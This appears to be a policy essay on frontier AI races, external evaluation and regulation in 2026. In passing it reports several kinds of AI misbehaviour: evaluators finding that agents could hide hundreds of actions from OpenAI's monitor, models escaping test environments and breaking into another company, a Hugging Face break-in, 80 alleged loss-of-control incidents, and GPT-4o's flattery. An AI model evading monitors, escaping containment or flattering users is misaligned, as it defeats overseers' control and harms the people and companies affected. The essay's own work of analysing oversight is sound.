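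Customers had good reasons to switch providers that autumn. Google's introductory price for Carbon was about a fifth of OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra and a quarter of Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, launched the day before, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon, cel mai puternic model AI al companiei*. A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 5.5% higher than Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Companies choose which tests to advertise, but scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't seem to have left OpenAI far behind. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, so the next model it delays may be more dangerous.

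Safeguards cost money even when nothing is on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could run more experiments on the same chips, the kind of speed advantage that *s* stands for in the race model.

Competition for investors' money adds to the pressure, because frontier companies need it to buy computing power. A company that seems to be falling behind may have trouble paying for its next model. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and had put off its stock market listing until 2027. The release came two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. That would have suited OpenAI, though there is no public evidence that investors influenced the timing.

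Anthropic's flotation on 19 November gave it a new group of owners to satisfy. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the time it announced its delays, according to Scripps News. Amodei called the delays costly, yet the shares rose on the day he announced them. That one-day rise doesn't show that shareholders would accept a year's delay, especially if a competitor took Anthropic's customers during it. Anthropic has some legal room to resist shareholders because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But shareholders who dislike the result can still sell, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

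### Staff

Employees can push a company to speed up or slow down. Many own shares and would gain from a successful launch, and a researcher who wants to work on the most capable models may leave a company that stops building them. But concerns among OpenAI's researchers led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and more than 1,100 people at the leading companies signed the July letter asking for a way to slow down.

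Staff who worry about safety have some power because their skills are scarce. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. When people like him leave, a company loses their work and some of its ability to recruit others. These employees also know about problems before customers and investors do, so they may be the only group able to object before a release.

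### Rivalry with China

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An American law could stop American companies from racing one another, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. The two countries would be like the two teams in the race model, with no authority above them to impose a penalty.

This is a serious argument against a slowdown of several years, but it applies much less to the delays companies have actually considered. OpenAI's 11-day pause used up only a small part of the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. The rival most likely to benefit was Anthropic, which released a new frontier model two days after the pause began. When an American company says it can't wait a few weeks because of China, it may actually be worried about another American company.

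### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which makes it harder for AI companies to adopt the obvious solution of slowing down together. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement among AI companies would slow a dangerous product rather than a safety device, but a court might still treat it as an agreement not to compete on innovation.

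Antitrust law leaves some room for agreements to slow down. Gan explains that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan thinks agreements about safety standards and the pace of research can be separated from agreements about prices or output. An agreement to delay a commercial release would be harder to defend than one to delay training, because customers would be waiting for a finished product.

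Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Antitrust law doesn't prevent a government from making everyone wait, or one company from waiting alone. It mainly blocks private agreements, which would be the quickest way for companies to get the benefits of a common rule.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes competition can also make companies safer, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". If a careful company publishes its safety methods, others can adopt them. If it attracts the best researchers, others have to match its practices to compete for staff. If it publishes detailed accounts of its risks, the public learns what to demand from every AI company.

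Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen this firsthand, but he is also describing the success of his own strategy, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that adopted them.

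Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In its first version, OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if its risk remained critical after safeguards. By 2025, at least 12 companies had frameworks. One careful company seems to have raised the standards of others, although governments were pushing in the same direction. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks.

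Later events fit the theory less well. Stelling and colleagues' low scores suggest that rivals had copied the form of a framework more readily than its hardest part, which is defining how much risk to accept. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to respond to less careful rivals, and ten months later Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, partly because others were carrying on. Anthropic's example hadn't produced a dependable industry-wide commitment to stop.

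The two race models suggest why safety practices that cause short delays might spread more easily than those that cause long ones. In Han and colleagues' model, even a tiny speed advantage wins the whole prize, so shortening the delay wouldn't stop a careless rival from winning. In Gan's, a one-month lead improves a company's odds against a rival by only about 8%. If Gan's model is closer to reality, the chance to hire better researchers could easily make up for a practice that takes a few days. A practice that takes a year multiplies a rival's odds by 2.5, so the recruitment benefit would have to be very large to make up for it.

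Amodei also acknowledges that a company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards if it leads the field, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Judging that would require comparing the safety practices rivals adopted because of Anthropic with the capability progress they made because they were trying to catch up. Researchers could start with the safety practices, since the dates on which companies adopt them are mostly public. The effect on capabilities is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

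## Who should decide that a model is ready

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed its next training run, each company decided for itself what to stop and what would count as enough progress to start again. An outside tester or a government could make these decisions instead, or make them jointly with the company.

| Who decides | What they can see | What they can stop | Whom they answer to |
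|---|---|---|---|
| The company | All its own models, staff and records | Training, internal use and release | Directors, owners and courts |
| An outside tester | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing, but a tester can publish a warning | The tester's own board and funders, and the company under contract |
| The state | What companies volunteer or the law compels | What the law allows, often nothing before release | Voters and courts, in a democracy |

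### The company as its own judge

The company that develops a model knows the most about it and can act fastest. OpenAI's managers could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra as soon as researchers persuaded them, without a hearing or a court order. But outsiders can't rely on a company's promise to stop if they can't tell when the promise applies.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. The frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final say. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, so immature science explains only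 some of the weakness. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice.

### Testing from outside

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. The company still decides whether a model is ready, and it may also control what the testers publish. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version without safeguards and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report.

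Outside experts can still disagree publicly with a company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported it. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR considered it weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The review gave readers a reason to doubt Anthropic's conclusion, but METR had no power to make the company change its plans.

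### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators embedded in an AI company, with almost as much access as employees, can find out whether its monitoring would catch an AI agent misbehaving on its internal systems, which testers who can only send questions to a finished model can't do. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

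The first trials found real problems. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a summary and couldn't reveal what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked this.

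Outside researchers who separately investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They considered those agents much less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

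Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that determine how useful an embedded assessment can be:

1. Which systems and practices the evaluators examine.
2. How they gather information from computer systems, staff and documents.
3. How long they stay.
4. When they visit, and whether they can arrive unannounced.
5. What terms protect their independence and the company's secrets.
6. What they can publish.
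7. Whom they can alert if the company ignores a serious problem.

They recommend continuous assessments that cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the models' alignment. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. The evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the board and, if that failed, to the government.

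### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to assessors having other significant business with the companies they assess.

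Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the promise. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and broadly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

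Even so, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. METR's team is also small. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

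OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their tasks are much narrower.

| Assessor | Task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
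| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von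 Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said such conversations matter because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine. But these terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would at least examine how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

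Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators could take secrets to a rival, or attackers could steal secrets from the evaluators. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believed no sensitive information had been exposed. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, making them wait before they join a competitor, and restricting what they can take off site. These measures protect secrets without letting the company choose which of its employees the evaluators meet.

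### What governments can require

No general AI law lets the US government require a safety test or block the release of a frontier model. President Trump's executive order on AI, issued before Anthropic's proposal of June 2026, gave the government a greater role but didn't make testing mandatory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers.

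On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company can apparently satisfy the accord with much less than employee-like access.

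Three states have gone further, though mainly by requiring companies to disclose what they do. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that what would count as a violation is unclear. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy, so the document the state can enforce may not be the one that guides the company.

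New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, but the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its latest model is safe.

The EU has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so it may only question a company about a model after its release. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires independent outside evaluations of the most capable models.

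China is the only one of these jurisdictions with a general check before public release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would do little about a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

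| Jurisdiction | Testing or audit | Power to stop a release | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | CAISI tests by agreement | None under a general AI law | No such law |
| California | Developers publish their own assessments | None before release | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Developers publish their own safety plans | None before release | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Independent audit every year | None before release | Passed in 2026 |
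| EU | The Commission can evaluate a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| UK | The AI Security Institute tests by agreement | None | No such law |
| China | Security assessment before public launch | Regulators can keep an unregistered service from the public | 15 August 2023 |

Governments can also act after something goes wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A successful lawsuit could make companies more careful with future models, but it comes too late to decide whether the models involved were ready.

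### Proposals for mandatory testing

In June, Amodei proposed giving the US government a power it lacks, to block or reverse the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws because nobody understood the risks well enough in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules. Axios noted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that his proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

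One of several proposals in Congress, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run the testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part before releasing them, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

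The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would rely on private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including risk from models used only inside the company. The bill would also allow emergency restrictions when catastrophe is imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits aren't enough and wants mandatory government review, according to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go beyond testing and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

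Amodei added in November that passing the required tests shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits if it had failed to take reasonable care. Without that rule, a company that knew about a danger the official tests had missed would have less reason to fix it.

### No agreed pass mark

A regulator that can block a model needs to know when to do so, but tests before release leave much uncertain. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that badly designed rules could obstruct progress without making AI safer, and that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop. He wanted companies to try rough safety commitments, find the flaws and improve them quickly, as they do with software.

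This is a good argument against writing today's test scores into law, but a weaker one against requiring companies to submit to testing. A law can specify who gets access and what they publish while letting experts update the tests. Companies have also weakened their commitments when they were free to revise them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Political misuse

A government with the power to block models could use it against companies or opinions it dislikes, and a clear pass mark won't prevent this if the test measures the wrong thing. China's system shows that the risk is real. Its 2024 technical standard for generative AI requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more questions, but the first category of risk it lists is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system.

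Democracies have also sought broad restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this draft in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and they see the US government's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" as a recent example of worrying government control. They expect demands for government power to keep growing unless supporters say in advance where they would stop.

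Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers he names and add protections against favouritism. The FRONTIER Act would let companies seek administrative review of an emergency order, with limited access to the courts. Such protections would work better if officials also had to publish their reasons and meet a deadline, since a company whose model is held in review for a year may be ruined even if it eventually wins.

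### An advantage for large companies

Mandatory testing could also protect today's leading AI companies from competition. amuse imagines a system with only three approved inspectors and a nine-month wait for each appointment. A new company might run out of money before anyone tested its model, even if the model was safe.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by requiring licensed verifiers only for companies that both have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. It would also have Congress's audit office check every year whether there are enough verifiers. However, these thresholds might miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build a very dangerous model. A threshold based on computing power or tested ability would be more likely to catch that model, but would also burden more newcomers.

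In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that any AI policy should avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few firms. A waiting list for tests could have both effects, because a developer that stopped to fix a problem might lose its place.

### Open-weight models outside the system

A US regulator could stop an American company from publishing a model's weights, but it could not stop a Chinese company, and Americans could download that company's model. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments that tried to close this gap would end up restricting open-weight models generally, and perhaps ordinary access to capable closed models.

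Open-weight models are currently about four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. If a regulator held back a closed model for three months, defenders could use most of that lead to prepare, but if it held the model back for a year, attackers would probably have something similar long before the review ended. Unless other countries adopt similar rules, a national power to block releases is therefore useful mainly for controlling when a capability first appears.

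### The burden of proof

Who has to prove what matters mainly when test results are unclear. Suppose testers examine 100 models. They clear 65, find five dangerous, and can't decide about the other 30, three of which would cause serious harm. If regulators must prove danger, all 30 go on sale. If developers must prove safety, the three harmful models are held back, but so are 27 harmless ones. This stricter rule is better only if one harmful release does more damage than holding back nine harmless models.

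People who fear a pandemic will think the damage is far more than nine times as great, but people who expect faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI reversed in days, may not. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for restrictions based on harm that hasn't happened yet. In his June essay, Amodei says the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety". This suggests that developers must prove their models are safe, but the power he proposes applies only once somebody has determined that a model presents unacceptable risks.

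The burden of proof could also change with a model's ability. A regulator would have to show that a model below a capability threshold is dangerous, and a developer would have to show that a model above it is safe. The safety thresholds that Amodei proposed on 30 November would work roughly like this for further development. This arrangement spares developers of ordinary models from having to prove safety, but it depends heavily on a test that can show which side of the threshold a model is on.

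### Medicines and aircraft

Under a 1938 US law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the government objected. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for approval and also prove that the drug works. An AI law could begin with the 1938 rule, which would give regulators time to intervene without letting their delays block every release.

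Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI to medicines and argues that laboratories should keep developing models freely but face stricter tests before releasing them to the public. But unlike an experimental drug, an AI model can escape its test environment and break into another company, as models did during testing in 2026. A rule that applies only at release would not address that danger.

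The comparison with drug approval has other weaknesses. A drug company tests a particular dose for a particular disease in patients like those who will take it, whereas people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything and use the answer to hurt somebody else. Drug approval is also so slow that a frontier model would be obsolete by the end of it. Amodei presents drug regulation as an example for AI regulation to follow, yet complains in the same essay that a typical drug candidate takes seven to eight years to get through the system.

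Aircraft certification depends on engineering knowledge that AI developers don't have. Manufacturers of large airliners have to show that a catastrophic failure of a system would happen only about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance that a part and its backups all fail together, so they don't have to test an aircraft for that long. AI developers can't break a model down like this, and they would need about three billion hours without a failure to show such a low failure rate by testing alone.

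Regulators may also depend on the company they are supposed to check. The US aviation authority let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings triggered software that pushed their noses down. So in addition to a law that requires approval, the regulator needs experts who can understand the evidence and who don't work for the developer.

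### What the public wants

Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

These answers show broad support for safety rules, but not who people think should apply them. Someone might want AI to slow down and still distrust a federal agency with the power to block a model. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would wait three months for a better medical assistant while hospitals improved their security, and whether they would trust the developer, an independent tester or the government to decide when the wait should end.

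Public support may not be enough to produce a strong law soon, because Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto a bill. In the Congress that takes office in January 2027, Democrats will have 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of 435 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects a better chance for narrower measures, such as making companies protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models.
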